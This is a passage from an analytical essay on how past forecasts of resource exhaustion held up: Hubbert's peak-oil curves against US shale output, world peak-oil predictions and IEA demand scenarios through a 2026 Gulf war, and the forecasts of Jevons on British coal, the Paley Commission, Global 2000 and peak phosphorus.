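This is the equation of a straight line. In the example with r at 6 percent and U at 200 billion barrels, yearly output is 4.5 percent of Q when Q is 50 billion, 3 percent at 100 billion, 1.5 percent at 150 billion and zero at 200 billion. A forecaster can therefore plot the ratio for past years, extend the line to the horizontal axis and read off U without a geologist's estimate.

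In 1982 Hubbert applied this method to discoveries in the lower 48 states. The points for 1955 to 1980 lay close to a line that reached zero at 164.6 billion barrels. A logistic fit gave 162.3 billion and the drilling records gave 162.7 billion, so he put the total at 163 billion, plus or minus 2 billion. All three calculations used the record of discoveries in the kinds of rock that companies already knew how to exploit, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

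When a new kind of deposit becomes usable, U increases and a line fitted to the earlier data no longer leads to it. In the United States, yearly output fell to about 0.9 percent of cumulative output in 2008. Under Hubbert's model it should have kept falling towards zero, but by 2019 it had risen to about 2 percent. A line through those two points slopes upward, so it never reaches zero and gives no total. The same problem arises with world data. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* gets a total of 1.74 trillion barrels from figures up to 2016, although past output and proven reserves together already came to 3.1 trillion.

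Another weakness of fitting a bell curve directly to yearly output is that different totals can fit the same data about equally well. Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert's model* shows that a total twice as large as Hubbert's fits past American output about as well as his does. Early in a resource's history, output has not yet reached the part of the curve that would distinguish a large total from a small one.

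Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, tested Hubbert's approach on data from a simulated world oil industry. The approach could accurately estimate total recoverable oil twenty years before production peaked, while estimates by geological analogy were too high. The result applies to the real industry only as far as the simulation resembles it, and the real industry later extracted oil from rock that had contributed almost nothing to the earlier data.

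### Date, height and decline

The American output figures in the last column below come from Deming (2023), *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, and include Alaska, which the 1962 forecast left out. All quantities are in billions of barrels.

| | 1956, lower total | 1956, higher total | 1962 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate recovery | 150 | 200 | 170 | 239 already extracted by 2021 |
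| Year of peak | 1965 | 1970 | 1967 | 1970 |
| Output at peak | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Output in 2019 | about 0.3 | about 0.7 | about 0.3 | 4.5 |

Hubbert's date was very good, but it came from the higher of his two totals. In 1956 he treated 150 billion barrels as his estimate and 200 billion as an allowance for error. By 1982 he was describing the two figures as the range of opinion in the industry, which makes 1970 look more like his original forecast than it was. Even a five-year error would have been small. He recalled that oil companies in 1956 expected no shortage before 2000, and extending the trend would have given a forecast of more growth. Hubbert predicted a change of direction, and comparisons of World3 with past data have not yet shown that the model can do the same.

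The predicted peak was too low, by 14 percent even with the higher estimate of total recoverable oil. One reason is that the industry had been producing less than it could. State regulators limited production to support prices, and according to Oil & Gas Journal, wells capable of producing 3.6 million barrels a day stood idle in 1962 while the rest produced 7.1 million. As companies brought idle wells into use, output rose above the curve.

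For about ten years the decline was close to the forecast. The 1962 equation gives about 2.5 billion barrels for 1979, and the lower 48 states produced 2.45 billion. Oil prices had risen several-fold by then and companies were drilling far more, so depletion of the fields then in use can explain the fall, but weak demand cannot.

Over the next three decades output fell much more slowly than it had risen. The equation gives only 0.6 billion barrels for 2008, but the whole country produced 1.8 billion that year, about 1.6 billion of it in the lower 48 states. The symmetrical curve was therefore badly wrong before shale oil made much difference.

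Then output more than doubled in eleven years. It passed the 1970 peak in 2018, when it reached 4 billion barrels, and has since set further records. *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), puts average output in 2025 at 13.7 million barrels a day. That is 5 billion barrels a year, over 40 percent more than in 1970. The EIA expects 13.8 million barrels a day for 2026.

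The lower 48 states have exceeded their 1970 peak, so Alaska does not account for the new records. Based on the figures in EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026), these states produced about 4.1 billion barrels in 2025, excluding federal waters in the Gulf. In 1970 they produced 3.24 billion, including offshore fields.

### Oil from tight rock

In an ordinary oil field, oil moves through connected pores in sandstone or limestone towards a well. Shale and other tight rocks can also contain a lot of oil, but their pores barely connect, so a vertical well collects very little. Drillers now go down two or three kilometres, turn the drill and continue sideways through the oil-bearing layer, often for another two or three. They then pump in water and sand at high pressure, one stretch of the well at a time. The water cracks the rock, and the sand holds the cracks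 open so that oil can flow out. Output from each well drops steeply within a year or two, so companies must keep drilling to maintain production.

Neither technique was new. Companies had been fracturing vertical wells commercially since 1949, and in 1957 Hubbert co-wrote a well-known paper on the mechanics of fracturing. Gas producers in Texas made it profitable to combine fracturing with horizontal drilling in the early 2000s, and oil producers in North Dakota and Texas soon copied them. A large quantity of oil had moved from resources to reserves, although the amount in the rock had not changed.

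### Natural gas

Hubbert's gas forecasts followed a similar course. In 1956 he assumed a total of 850 trillion cubic feet and expected output to peak in about 1970 at 14 trillion a year. In 1962 he estimated future gas discoveries from future oil discoveries, assuming 6,250 to 7,500 cubic feet of gas per barrel of oil. This gave a total of about 1,000 trillion and a peak of 18 to 20 trillion a year in about 1977. In 1972 he moved the peak to about 1975 and raised it to 24 trillion.

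Natural gas output reached 22.6 trillion cubic feet in 1973 and then began to fall. Hubbert's 1956 forecast had put the peak only three years too early, but the actual peak was 60 percent higher than he predicted. In 1980 he estimated that production would ultimately total 870 trillion cubic feet, plus or minus 30 trillion. He thought a figure up to 10 percent above that range was possible but improbable, and that estimates two or three times as large as his were no longer scientifically respectable.

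Gas output passed its old peak in about 2011, several years before oil did, because companies fractured shale for gas first. The EIA reports a record 39 trillion cubic feet for 2025, nearly three times the peak in Hubbert's 1956 forecast. The United States has produced roughly 1,000 trillion cubic feet since 1980 alone, more than he estimated it would ever produce. The link between gas and oil also broke down, since much of the new gas comes from Appalachian shale that yields little oil.

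### Was the theory falsified?

Deming argues that the return to growth falsified Hubbert's theory, and that the theory was unsound from the beginning because Hubbert admitted that output could peak more than once. If one peak can follow another, a single curve cannot show when a resource will run out. Deming's best example comes from the 1956 paper itself. Oil output in Illinois peaked before 1910 and then declined for about 25 years. After geologists began using seismic surveys to find oil beneath the glacial deposits that cover the state, output rose to a second peak in 1940, about four times as high as the first. Hubbert used Ohio as his example of a single decline, but in 2019 Ohio produced more oil than at its peak in the 1890s.

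Hubbert answered that irregularities in small areas cancel out across a country with thousands of fields. That is reasonable for accidents of local geology and timing, but it does not work for a new technique that companies can apply in many states at once, as they did with horizontal drilling.

Deming goes too far when he concludes that a single curve had little or no predictive value. The curve predicted the turning point to within a few years, and it predicted the decline that followed, which lasted 38 years. His statement that output in 2019 was "more than 13 times" Hubbert's most likely figure can also mislead, because it compares 2019 with the very low level that the curve had reached by then. Output in 2019 was about two-thirds higher than the predicted peak.

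He also blames Hubbert's politics. In the 1930s Hubbert helped lead Technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers, not markets, to run the economy. Those politics may help explain why Hubbert gave prices so little weight, but they are not evidence about how much oil there was.

Hubbert's defenders say he was forecasting conventional oil, extracted by the methods of his time. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* calls his forecasts "prescient", and *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest*, in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, has a section titled "What He Really Said". The 1956 paper supports them on methods, since it defines its totals as oil "producible by methods now in use" and notes that companies were recovering only about a third of the oil underground.

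The paper gives less support to the claim about conventional oil. Hubbert counted oil shale separately and put the American supply at 1,000 billion barrels, but by oil shale he meant rock like Colorado's, which contains solid organic matter that has to be heated to make oil. The wells of the shale boom produce liquid crude, which official statistics count together with oil from ordinary fields.

Hubbert also thought that better technology would come too slowly to affect the date of the peak and would probably make the decline gentler. This described the years up to 2008 well. He did not suggest that technology could produce a second, higher peak, although he had just described such a peak in Illinois.

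The defence is weaker for his later work. In 1982 he defined U as "the ultimate amount of oil that will ever be produced", with no mention of present methods. He excluded oil from shale and from Alaska, but thought that future technology and geological uncertainties together might add as much as 20 percent to his estimate. That would bring the total for the lower 48 states to about 196 billion barrels.

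By 2021 the United States had extracted 239 billion barrels of oil. Alaska and tight rock had each contributed roughly 20 billion, leaving about 200 billion of conventional oil from the lower 48 states. That equals Hubbert's higher 1956 estimate of the total, and these fields were still producing more than a billion barrels a year. So Hubbert's totals were too low even on his defenders' terms, though not by a large factor.

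If the forecast applies only to existing methods, as this defence holds, it can predict when output from known kinds of field will decline, but not whether the country will run short of oil. Hubbert partly accepted this in 1956, when he wrote that the United States could still make liquid fuels from coal and oil shale after oil production peaked. He also expected nuclear power to supply far more energy than fossil fuels had.

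Deming says that Hubbert's critics were right, but some were more accurate than others. The oil economist Richard Gonzalez wrote in 1957 that 150 to 200 billion barrels would prove too low and that 300 billion was reasonable. With about 258 billion extracted by the end of 2025, his figure looks much better than Hubbert's. McKelvey was right that new techniques would enlarge the supply, but he told the National Academy of Sciences in 1962 that even 590 billion barrels was conservative, according to a letter quoted in Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament*. Anyone who planned on that figure would have expected output to grow until about 2000, but it fell for most of the thirty years before then.

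## Forecasts of a world oil peak

A world oil peak would matter far more than an American one, because the United States could import more oil when its output fell, but the world as a whole cannot. Hubbert first drew a curve for the world in 1956. According to Oil & Gas Journal, he assumed an ultimate recovery of 1,250 billion barrels and put the peak in about 2000, at 12.5 billion barrels a year. He later raised the total to about 2,000 billion barrels and expected a peak of about 40 billion barrels a year in about 1995, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*.

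World output in 1995 was about 23 billion barrels and still rising. Hubbert's later forecast failed mainly because consumption grew more slowly than it had in the 1960s. A peak of 40 billion barrels a year from a total of 2,000 billion implies early growth of 8 percent a year, but growth averaged less than 1 percent after the price shock of 1973. By the end of 1995 the world had used about 750 billion barrels, a quarter less than the 1,000 billion at the halfway point of Hubbert's curve. If the total is 2,000 billion, the world reached the halfway point at the end of 2005.

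### The main forecasts

Several forecasters reached dates close to that one. In March 1998 Campbell and Laherrère wrote in "The End of Cheap Oil", an article in *Scientific American*, that conventional oil output would begin to fall before 2010. *Peak oil 20 years later* (2018) describes the article as a re-examination of Hubbert's model. Kenneth Deffeyes was a Princeton geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell. He took one of his totals, 1.8 trillion barrels, from Campbell, according to the book extract that Totten (2004) reposted in *Hubbert's Peak*, and later named late 2005 as the peak. Simmons set out his case about Saudi Arabia in *Twilight in the Desert* (2005).

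Robert Hirsch and two colleagues wrote a report on the risk of a world oil peak for the US Department of Energy in 2005. They listed other people's forecasts, which ranged from 2006 to no visible peak at all, but gave no date of their own. They concluded that a country would have to start a crash programme of substitute fuels and efficient vehicles twenty years before the peak to avoid a shortage. If governments waited until the peak, the shortage would last more than two decades.

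Other forecasters expected plenty of oil. In 2000 the EIA used a USGS estimate of about 3,000 billion barrels of conventional oil to calculate a central peak date of 2037. Cambridge Energy Research Associates (CERA), a consultancy led by Daniel Yergin, estimated 3,740 billion barrels in 2006, including unconventional oil, and expected a plateau no earlier than 2030.

| Forecast | Predicted peak | Ultimate recovery (billion barrels) | Outcome |
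|---|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | about 2000 | 1,250 | Output in 2000 was twice the predicted peak |
| Hubbert, 1969 | 1990 or 2000 | 1,350 or 2,100 | Output kept rising after both dates |
| Hubbert, 1970s | about 1995 | 2,000 | Output was little more than half the predicted peak, and rising |
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | before 2010 | 1,800 (conventional) | Conventional crude levelled off from about 2005, but total output rose |
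| Deffeyes, 2001 | 2001 to 2004 | 1,800 or 2,100 | As above |
| Deffeyes, 2005 | late 2005 | about 2,000 | As above |
| Simmons, 2005 | Saudi output near its peak | none | Saudi output was about a tenth higher in 2022 |
| Hirsch and colleagues, 2005 | no date | none | A statement of risk |
| EIA, 2000 | 2037 | 3,000 (conventional) | Too early to judge, but output has grown more slowly than assumed |
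| CERA, 2006 | plateau after 2030 | 3,740 (all types) | Too early to judge |

Campbell's record looks worse over a longer period. By 2004 he had been predicting the peak for about 15 years, according to Resilience's *Dire Prophecy*, a newspaper profile. A forecaster who keeps postponing the predicted date will eventually be close to any turning point, so the 1998 forecast deserves less credit than it would if it were his only one.

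Although the absence of a peak does not refute Hirsch's warning, his estimate of how slowly new supply grows was too pessimistic for American shale, where output rose from less than 1 million barrels a day in 2010 to 9 million in 2024 without a crash programme. His estimate was about right for Canada's oil sands. Kjell Aleklett, a professor at Uppsala University, told a US House hearing in 2005 that even a crash programme could produce no more than 3.6 million barrels a day from the oil sands by 2018, according to extracts on the blog Energy Skeptic. Actual output that year was about 3 million.

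### Ample oil at the wrong price

Official forecasters predicted oil volumes much more accurately than the peak forecasters did, although their forecasts tended to be too high. In the late 1990s the US Energy Information Administration expected the world to use about 40 billion barrels a year by 2020. Consumption reached almost 37 billion in 2019, the last year before the pandemic.

In 2004 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries had set up after the 1973 embargo, projected that demand in 2010 would be about 90 million barrels a day, which was only slightly too high. But the price it assumed for 2010 was far too low, at $22 a barrel in 2000 dollars. The actual price, in the same dollars, was about $60.

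Private forecasters made the same mistake. Late in 2004 Yergin expected oil to cost $38 a barrel a year later, but it cost about $60. In 2005 CERA thought world production capacity could reach about 101 million barrels a day by 2010. Output in 2010 was about 88 million, and even with OPEC's unused capacity added, the total was well below CERA's figure.

Campbell and Laherrère were right that oil prices would rise. In 1998, when Brent, the main international grade of crude, averaged $13 a barrel, they warned of "radical increases." In 2011 Brent averaged $111, about six times as much after inflation. Simmons overestimated the rise when he bet on a price of $200.

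Forecasters on both sides assumed a steady link between the amount of oil and its price. Optimists expected ample resources to keep oil cheap, while Simmons expected prices to keep multiplying because supply was strained. Between 2005 and 2014, the world had enough oil to increase its consumption, but only at an average price of about $86 a barrel.

### How Campbell and Laherrère reached their total

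At the start of 1998, official figures showed about 1,020 billion barrels of proved reserves, enough for 43 years at the current rate of use. Campbell and Laherrère rejected this static index, arguing that the reserve figures were unreliable, consumption was growing and output would fall long before the oil ran out. Campbell recalls in *Looking back 10 years* that their article grew out of a study for Petroconsultants, a Geneva firm with records of some 18,000 oil fields.

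Campbell and Laherrère first backdated discoveries, crediting later increases in a field's estimated yield to the year the field was found. If engineers found a field in 1965, estimated that it would yield 1 billion barrels, and raised the estimate to 2 billion in 1985, official statistics would show a gain of 1 billion barrels in 1985, while Campbell and Laherrère would credit all 2 billion to 1965. Counted this way, discoveries had peaked in the early 1960s, and in the 1990s companies were finding about 7 billion barrels a year while extracting more than three times as much.

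They then estimated how much companies would still find. In one method they plotted the oil discovered in a region against the number of exploratory wells. The largest fields turn up early because they are hard to miss, so the curve climbs steeply and then flattens towards a maximum. They also extended the decline of ageing fields, fitted a curve to the sizes of known fields, and matched output to discoveries decades earlier. Their result had three parts:

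800 billion already extracted + 850 billion in known fields + 150 billion undiscovered = 1,800 billion barrels

Oil production that follows a symmetrical curve would peak once 900 billion barrels had been produced. The world would reach that point in about 2002 at the 1998 rate of use.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis forecasts for oil supply, price* points out that past output and official proved reserves together came to 1,830 billion barrels at the end of 1997, more than Campbell's total at the time. Campbell replied that the official reserves were wrong. His most optimistic scenario had a total of 2,250 billion barrels, with output peaking at about 28 billion a year in 2010. World crude output was about 27 billion barrels in 2010 but kept rising, to about 30 billion in 2018.

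### Doubts about OPEC's reserves

The official reserve figures deserved suspicion. In the late 1980s, six of OPEC's eleven members raised their reported reserves by 42 to 197 percent, adding a total of 287 billion barrels without any major discovery. OPEC based export quotas partly on reserves, so each member had a reason to report more. Campbell and Laherrère accepted that some increase was justified, because the private companies that previously ran the fields had made cautious estimates.

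Later evidence is mixed. In 2006 the newsletter *Petroleum Intelligence Weekly* reported internal Kuwaiti records that put the country's reserves at 48 billion barrels, about half the official 99 billion. In 2019 Saudi Arabia published the result of an outside audit that confirmed its figure of more than 260 billion barrels. The Saudis commissioned the audit, but the firm that carried it out had a reputation to protect.

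The article's total of 1,800 billion barrels was too low, even if reported reserves are heavily discounted. Companies extracted roughly 650 billion barrels of conventional crude between the article's estimate and 2024, which by its figures would leave only about 350 billion. OPEC now puts world reserves at about 1,570 billion barrels. Subtracting Venezuela's 300 billion, most of which is extra-heavy oil, and halving the rest still leaves more than 600 billion.

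### The step that failed

Backdating was a sensible way to find out when companies had discovered their oil, but it was a mistake to treat the resulting curve as nearly complete. Engineers had had thirty years to revise their estimates for a field found in 1965 but hardly any time for one found in 1995, so recent discoveries looked smaller than they would later turn out to be. Extending the trend to zero therefore made the estimated total too low as well. Campbell and Laherrère argued that later revisions should cancel out because their estimates for known fields were as likely to be too high as too low, but the revisions were upward on balance.

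Africa is a useful check on the drilling curve because little of its oil comes from shale or oil sands. The curve gave a theoretical maximum of 192 billion barrels for the continent and a practical limit of about 165 billion. African producers have now extracted roughly 150 billion barrels and report more than 120 billion in reserves. Even if half of those reserves do not exist, the total exceeds the theoretical maximum.

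By 2024 the world had extracted about 1,450 billion barrels of conventional oil, or 81 percent of the estimated total of 1,800 billion. If production had followed a symmetrical curve, output would have been 37 percent below its peak by then, but it was about 9 percent below.

Deffeyes also had trouble with Hubbert's straight-line method, because later data departed from the line. In the newsletter of the International Association for Energy Economics, a critic compared his warning with that of a Michigan professor who, in about 1920, expected to see roadsides littered with cars that had run out of fuel. Earlier false alarms are a reason for caution, but they do not identify the error in a new calculation.

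Campbell and Laherrère expected the industry to produce 700 billion barrels of unconventional oil over sixty years. That is an average of 32 million barrels a day, far more than shale, oil sands and extra-heavy oil together have yet supplied. But they thought the industry could not expand this production quickly enough to offset the decline in conventional oil. Conventional oil declined much less than they expected, and shale, which they had not singled out, grew quickly.

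### World output by type

World oil supply averaged a record 106.3 million barrels a day or so in 2025, according to figures in the IEA's *Oil Market Report* for August 2026. This total includes all liquid fuels, some of which do not come from oil wells. The table gives approximate breakdowns for 2024 and for 2008, when conventional crude production reached its highest level so far.

| Million barrels a day | 2008 | 2024 |
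|---|---|---|
| Conventional crude | 69.5 | about 63 |
| Gas liquids | about 11 | about 20 |
| Shale (tight) oil | less than 1 | about 10 |
| Oil sands and extra-heavy oil | about 2 | about 4 |
| Biofuels, refinery gains and other | about 4 | about 6 |
| Total | about 87 | about 103 |

All the growth in oil supply since 2008 came from outside conventional crude. Gas liquids, such as propane and ethane, come out of the ground with natural gas, and a barrel of them contains about a third less energy than a barrel of crude. Refinery gains are only the extra volume that crude takes up when refiners split it into lighter products. So the energy supply grew more slowly than the number of barrels.

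The best evidence for the peak forecasters is that conventional crude output barely grew from 2005, although the price of oil more than doubled, giving companies a strong incentive to produce more. Few official forecasts in 2000 had suggested anything like this, but Campbell and Laherrère had written that high prices might curb demand and hold output flat for perhaps ten years.

They also thought that the Middle Eastern members of OPEC would probably supply half the world's oil by 2010, and that world output would then have to fall. The Middle East's share was about 30 percent in 2010. Oil fell from $112 a barrel in June 2014 to less than $50 the following January while consumption was still growing, whereas a forced decline in output would have raised prices and reduced consumption.

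Geology is also only part of the reason for the lower figure in 2024. By their own count, OPEC and its allies were holding back almost 6 million barrels a day that year to support the price, nearly the whole gap between 63 million and the 2008 record. In its 2024 outlook, the IEA warned of a surplus, with spare capacity rising to 8 million barrels a day by 2030. Conventional crude production may never pass its 2008 level, but its maximum is still unknown because the world has not yet needed to produce as much as it can.

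### From peak supply to peak demand

By then most forecasters who still expected a peak thought falling demand would cause it. Electric cars, more efficient engines and climate policy could reduce oil use while plenty remained underground. Such a peak would tend to lower the price of oil, whereas a peak caused by depletion would raise it.

Some early forecasts of peak demand failed, as the supply forecasts had. In 2020, during the pandemic, BP published three scenarios, and in two of them oil demand never fully regained its 2019 level. Actual demand passed that level in 2023. That year, The Edge Singapore reported, the IEA said the world was on track for all fossil fuels to peak before 2030. For the first time, every IEA scenario showed a near-term decline.

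In November 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) restored a scenario in which oil demand does not peak. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that demand in this scenario, which assumes no policies beyond those already in force, rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050. (The agency's long-term outlooks leave out biofuels, so these totals are lower than those in its monthly reports.) In the stated policies scenario, which also counts firm plans that are not yet law, demand still peaks at about 102 million around 2030. OPEC, whose members depend on oil sales, expected 123 million in 2050.

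OPEC responded to the change with an article called "The IEA's rendezvous with reality", according to The National's *Why the IEA and Opec are split on what comes next* (2026). The Trump administration had also threatened to leave the agency over its forecasts. The agency said the scenario was worth revisiting now that the pandemic was over. It added the scenario without withdrawing the old one. The difference between the two in 2035, 105 million barrels a day against about 101 million, depends on what governments do about cars and heating, and neither scenario projects an oil shortage.

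The outlook's oil prices support the same conclusion. EnergyAI's summary, *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025 (WEO-2025)*, lists $106 a barrel in 2050 under current policies and $76 under stated policies, in 2024 dollars. A price of $106 would be high, but below the 2011 to 2013 average after adjusting for inflation.

The IEA's 2026 outlook came out in November, nine months into a war in the Gulf. Its main scenarios hardly changed, Evans (2026) reports in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, but the agency added a case in which importing countries respond to the war by electrifying faster. In that case, oil demand would fall to 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*. Electric vehicles alone would replace more than 11 million barrels a day.

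The evidence so far does not show a peak in demand, although growth has slowed and is concentrated in fewer uses. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* for December 2025 estimated that demand rose by about 830,000 barrels a day, or 0.8 percent, in 2025, and forecast that the raw materials for plastics and chemicals would provide most of the growth in 2026. China had led world growth for two decades, but its use of petrol, diesel and jet fuel fell slightly in 2024. A peak in demand would begin with a slowdown like this, but growth has slowed to this rate before and then recovered.

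### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The fighting largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf through which ships normally carry about a fifth of the world's oil. Two weeks before the war, the IEA had expected a substantial oil surplus for the year, with Brent at about $70 a barrel (Argus Media, *IEA cuts oil demand growth forecast, keeps surplus*, 2026).

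Gulf producers soon had nowhere to put their oil and shut down wells. By May world supply was about 94.7 million barrels a day, 13.5 million less than before the war, according to figures in Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA: Oil market recovery clouded as Hormuz ceasefire collapses*. A ceasefire in mid-June let some tankers through, and supply rose by 4.1 million barrels a day in one month. Brent fell to $73.74 on 24 June, its lowest since before the war, according to AsiaOne's *Brent settles at lowest since before start of Iran war* (2026). After the ceasefire failed, Brent reached $117.64 on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *December Brent Posts Highest Close Since April Amid Oman Tanker Attack* (2026), and was back at about $95 in early December.

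In August the IEA expected supply to fall by 4.3 million barrels a day in 2026, to an average of 102 million, and demand to fall by only 1.6 million. The 2025 surplus and stored oil covered most of the difference. Stocks shrank by 410 million barrels between the end of February and the end of July. By late November the US government's emergency reserve was at its lowest since August 1982, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026).

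By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of output, equal to about 26 days of world supply in 2025. That oil, less than 0.2 percent of reported reserves, is still in the ground, so the war has if anything slowed depletion. Gulf output also recovered in June because two governments signed an agreement, which would not have restored output from depleted fields. The IEA projected a record 110.3 million barrels a day for 2027, assuming the strait reopens.

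A brief glut or shortage is weak evidence about whether world oil production is near its peak. American crude briefly traded below zero in April 2020, when the pandemic stopped people travelling, but by the spring of 2022 oil cost more than $100 a barrel. Deming thinks that shale had already refuted peak oil, but does not count the negative price as further evidence against it.

The war could still change when oil output peaks. Demand is falling in 2026 for the first time since the pandemic, and Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution told Inside Climate News that the disruption would probably hasten a long-term decline (*Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID*). If importers switch to electricity fast enough, 2025 could turn out to be the peak year. Prices after the strait reopens would help show whether depletion was the cause. If it was, oil would stay expensive even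 with Gulf producers pumping freely. In June, the price fell almost to its prewar level, when only some of the tankers had begun to move.

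## Less famous forecasts, including some that came true

Less famous forecasts have a more mixed record than *The Limits to Growth*, Ehrlich's bet and peak oil, the examples people usually cite when they say that warnings of shortage always fail. Supplies did run down in some regions and for some materials, and some forecasts of abundance failed as badly as any forecast of shortage.

### Jevons and British coal

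In the early 1860s the geologist Edward Hull estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons compared this with the 83.6 million tons mined in 1861 and assumed that output would keep growing by 3.5 percent a year. At that rate Britain would mine 2.6 billion tons in 1961 and use up the coal Hull had estimated in little more than a century. Like Meadows and colleagues a century later, Jevons argued that the exact size of the stock hardly mattered. He thought 50 percent more coal would delay the end of growth by perhaps a generation. The formula for the exponential index gives a delay of less than 12 years.

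Jevons did not believe that Britain would ever mine so much. He concluded that rising fuel costs would check Britain's progress within a century. If the check came within fifty years, he supposed, the country would by then be using three or four times as much coal as when he wrote. Output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, 48 years after he published, according to Our World in Data. That was more than three times the 1860s level.

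He was only partly right about the cause. Miners were working deeper and thinner seams by 1913, and output per miner had been falling since the 1880s. But Britain then lost export customers to foreign mines, and oil replaced coal in ships and later in trains. Even if miners had matched the 1913 record every year from 1861 to 2025, they would have extracted about 48 billion tonnes, little more than half of Hull's estimate. The British government's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (DUKES, 2026) puts output in 2025 at 120,000 tonnes and the coal still worth mining at about 3.8 billion tonnes.

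Jevons also called coal imports a commercial "absurdity", because replacing Britain's own output would take about 1,200 ships the size of the *Great Eastern*, the largest of the day. Britain's coal imports have exceeded its output since 2001. The figures in DUKES imply that net imports reached about 50 million tonnes in 2006, more than half of what Britain mined in 1861. Jevons saw little hope in better machinery, arguing that more efficient engines tend to increase total coal use. Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* quotes his view that coal-cutting machines would hardly help, because they might only make it worthwhile to work seams a few inches thinner. The decline of coal did lasting damage to mining towns in Wales, Scotland and northern England, while the national economy kept growing on other fuels.

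### Official warnings about American oil

In 1885 the state geologist of Pennsylvania called oil a "temporary and vanishing phenomenon" that young men would live to see end. He was nearly right about his own state, where output peaked in 1891. Federal officials made the same forecast for the whole country and were badly wrong. Crawford recounts that President Theodore Roosevelt warned state governors in 1908 of the "imminent exhaustion" of fossil fuels and other resources. A year later the USGS reported that oil output would soon decline markedly and reach zero in about 1935. It repeated the forecast for almost twenty years.

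American companies produced about 1 billion barrels of oil in 1935, more than five times as much as in 1909. They had found huge fields in Oklahoma and Texas in the meantime. Warnings that oil would run out could be expensive for people who believed them. The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie and a partner expected the wells to run dry, so they dug a pool to store 100,000 barrels until then. They gave up after losing many thousands of barrels.

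### The Paley Commission

President Truman set up the Paley Commission in 1951, after the Korean War drove up raw material prices. Its members wrote in 1952 that the country was running out of "the evident, the cheap, the accessible", as Landsberg recalls in *Resources for Freedom in Retrospect*. They did not expect any resource to run out entirely.

The commission projected American use of each mineral in 1975, by which it meant some time in the 1970s. Cooper (1975), in *Resource Needs Revisited*, compared the projections for 24 minerals with actual use in 1972. Half the projections were within 20 percent of actual use. The average error was 46 percent, but magnesium, cobalt and titanium account for almost half of the total error, and without them the average is 28 percent. The commission had expected magnesium use to grow nearly twentyfold, but it grew less than sixfold.

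Seventeen of the 24 projections were too high, although the economy grew faster than the commission expected. Cooper thinks this was mainly because the commission allowed for little technical change beyond what engineers already knew in 1950. Manufacturers then learned to make more from each tonne. For some minerals, higher prices also held down use.

The commission's warning about rising costs was half right. Wholesale prices in general rose by 46 percent between 1950 and 1972, and the prices of twelve of the 24 minerals rose by more. Copper went up by 139 percent and nickel by 216 percent, while manganese and sulphur became cheaper even before adjusting for inflation.

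William Paley, the commission's chairman, founded the research institute Resources for the Future to continue the work. The institute's *Population and Natural Resource Adequacy* later judged that world reserves of aluminium, lead, zinc, tungsten and sulphur were too small to meet its high projections of demand up to 2000, but none of the five ran out.

### The Global 2000 Report

In 1977 President Carter asked his officials to project the world's population, resources and environment to the end of the century, and they published the *Global 2000 Report* in 1980. Most of the projections below come from the summary in *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy*, a 1982 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment. The oil price comes from Philanthropy Roundtable's *Running Out of Evidence*, an attack on such forecasts. The rate of forest loss comes from Resources for the Future's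 *Entering the Twenty-First Century*, a review by Marion Clawson.

| Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 6.35 billion people in 2000 | About 6.1 billion |
| Food per person up 15 percent from 1970 to 2000, but only 9 percent in developing countries | Up about 15 percent, and about a quarter in developing countries |
| Real food prices at least double by 2000 | Prices fell, and in 2000 were close to their lowest on record |
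| Oil output peaks before 2000 | Output was still rising |
| Oil costs $40 a barrel in 1995, in 1979 dollars | Less than $9 |
| Nuclear and renewable energy up 226 percent from 1975 to 1990 | Output rather more than doubled |
| The world loses 18 to 20 million hectares of forest a year | About 8 million a year in the 1990s |

The report's population forecast was good, but its price forecasts were very poor. Officials had assembled the report from separate government models that disagreed with one another. The food model had real prices rising by 2.1 percent a year, while the economic model assumed that wheat would become 0.6 percent cheaper each year. The wheat assumption was closer to what happened than the published forecast of rising food prices.

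Carter's officials said they were projecting the effects of existing policies, not forecasting. Clawson called this distinction "mostly semantic" when analysts choose assumptions because they seem reasonable. Policymakers acted on such expectations. The Heritage Foundation's *Half-Truths and Consequences*, a hostile account, says the report helped shape a 1981 farm law that ended with the government paying farmers to leave land idle.

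Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn edited a rival volume, *The Resourceful Earth*, which relied more on extending past trends. In *Neo-Malthusians and Cornucopians put to the test*, Chenoweth and Feitelson (2005) compared the forecasts in the official report and its rival with conditions in 2000. They found the official report too pessimistic and *The Resourceful Earth* more accurate on many basic measures of human welfare, but thought neither had properly accounted for people's capacity to adapt.

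### Peak phosphorus

Phosphorus is a hard case for optimists because plants need it to grow and no other element can replace it. In 2009 Dana Cordell and two colleagues fitted a Hubbert curve to production of phosphate rock, the main source of phosphorus for fertiliser, and predicted a peak around 2033.

That date is still ahead, but the reserve estimate it was based on is already outdated. In 2011 the USGS raised its estimate of world reserves from 16 billion tonnes to 65 billion, mostly because of new figures for Morocco and Western Sahara. Present reserves would last about 300 years at the current rate of mining, and Crawford puts total deposits at more than 1,000 times annual use. But about two-thirds of the reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara, so a political interruption to supply looks more likely in the next few decades than a geological peak.

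### Where depletion did bind
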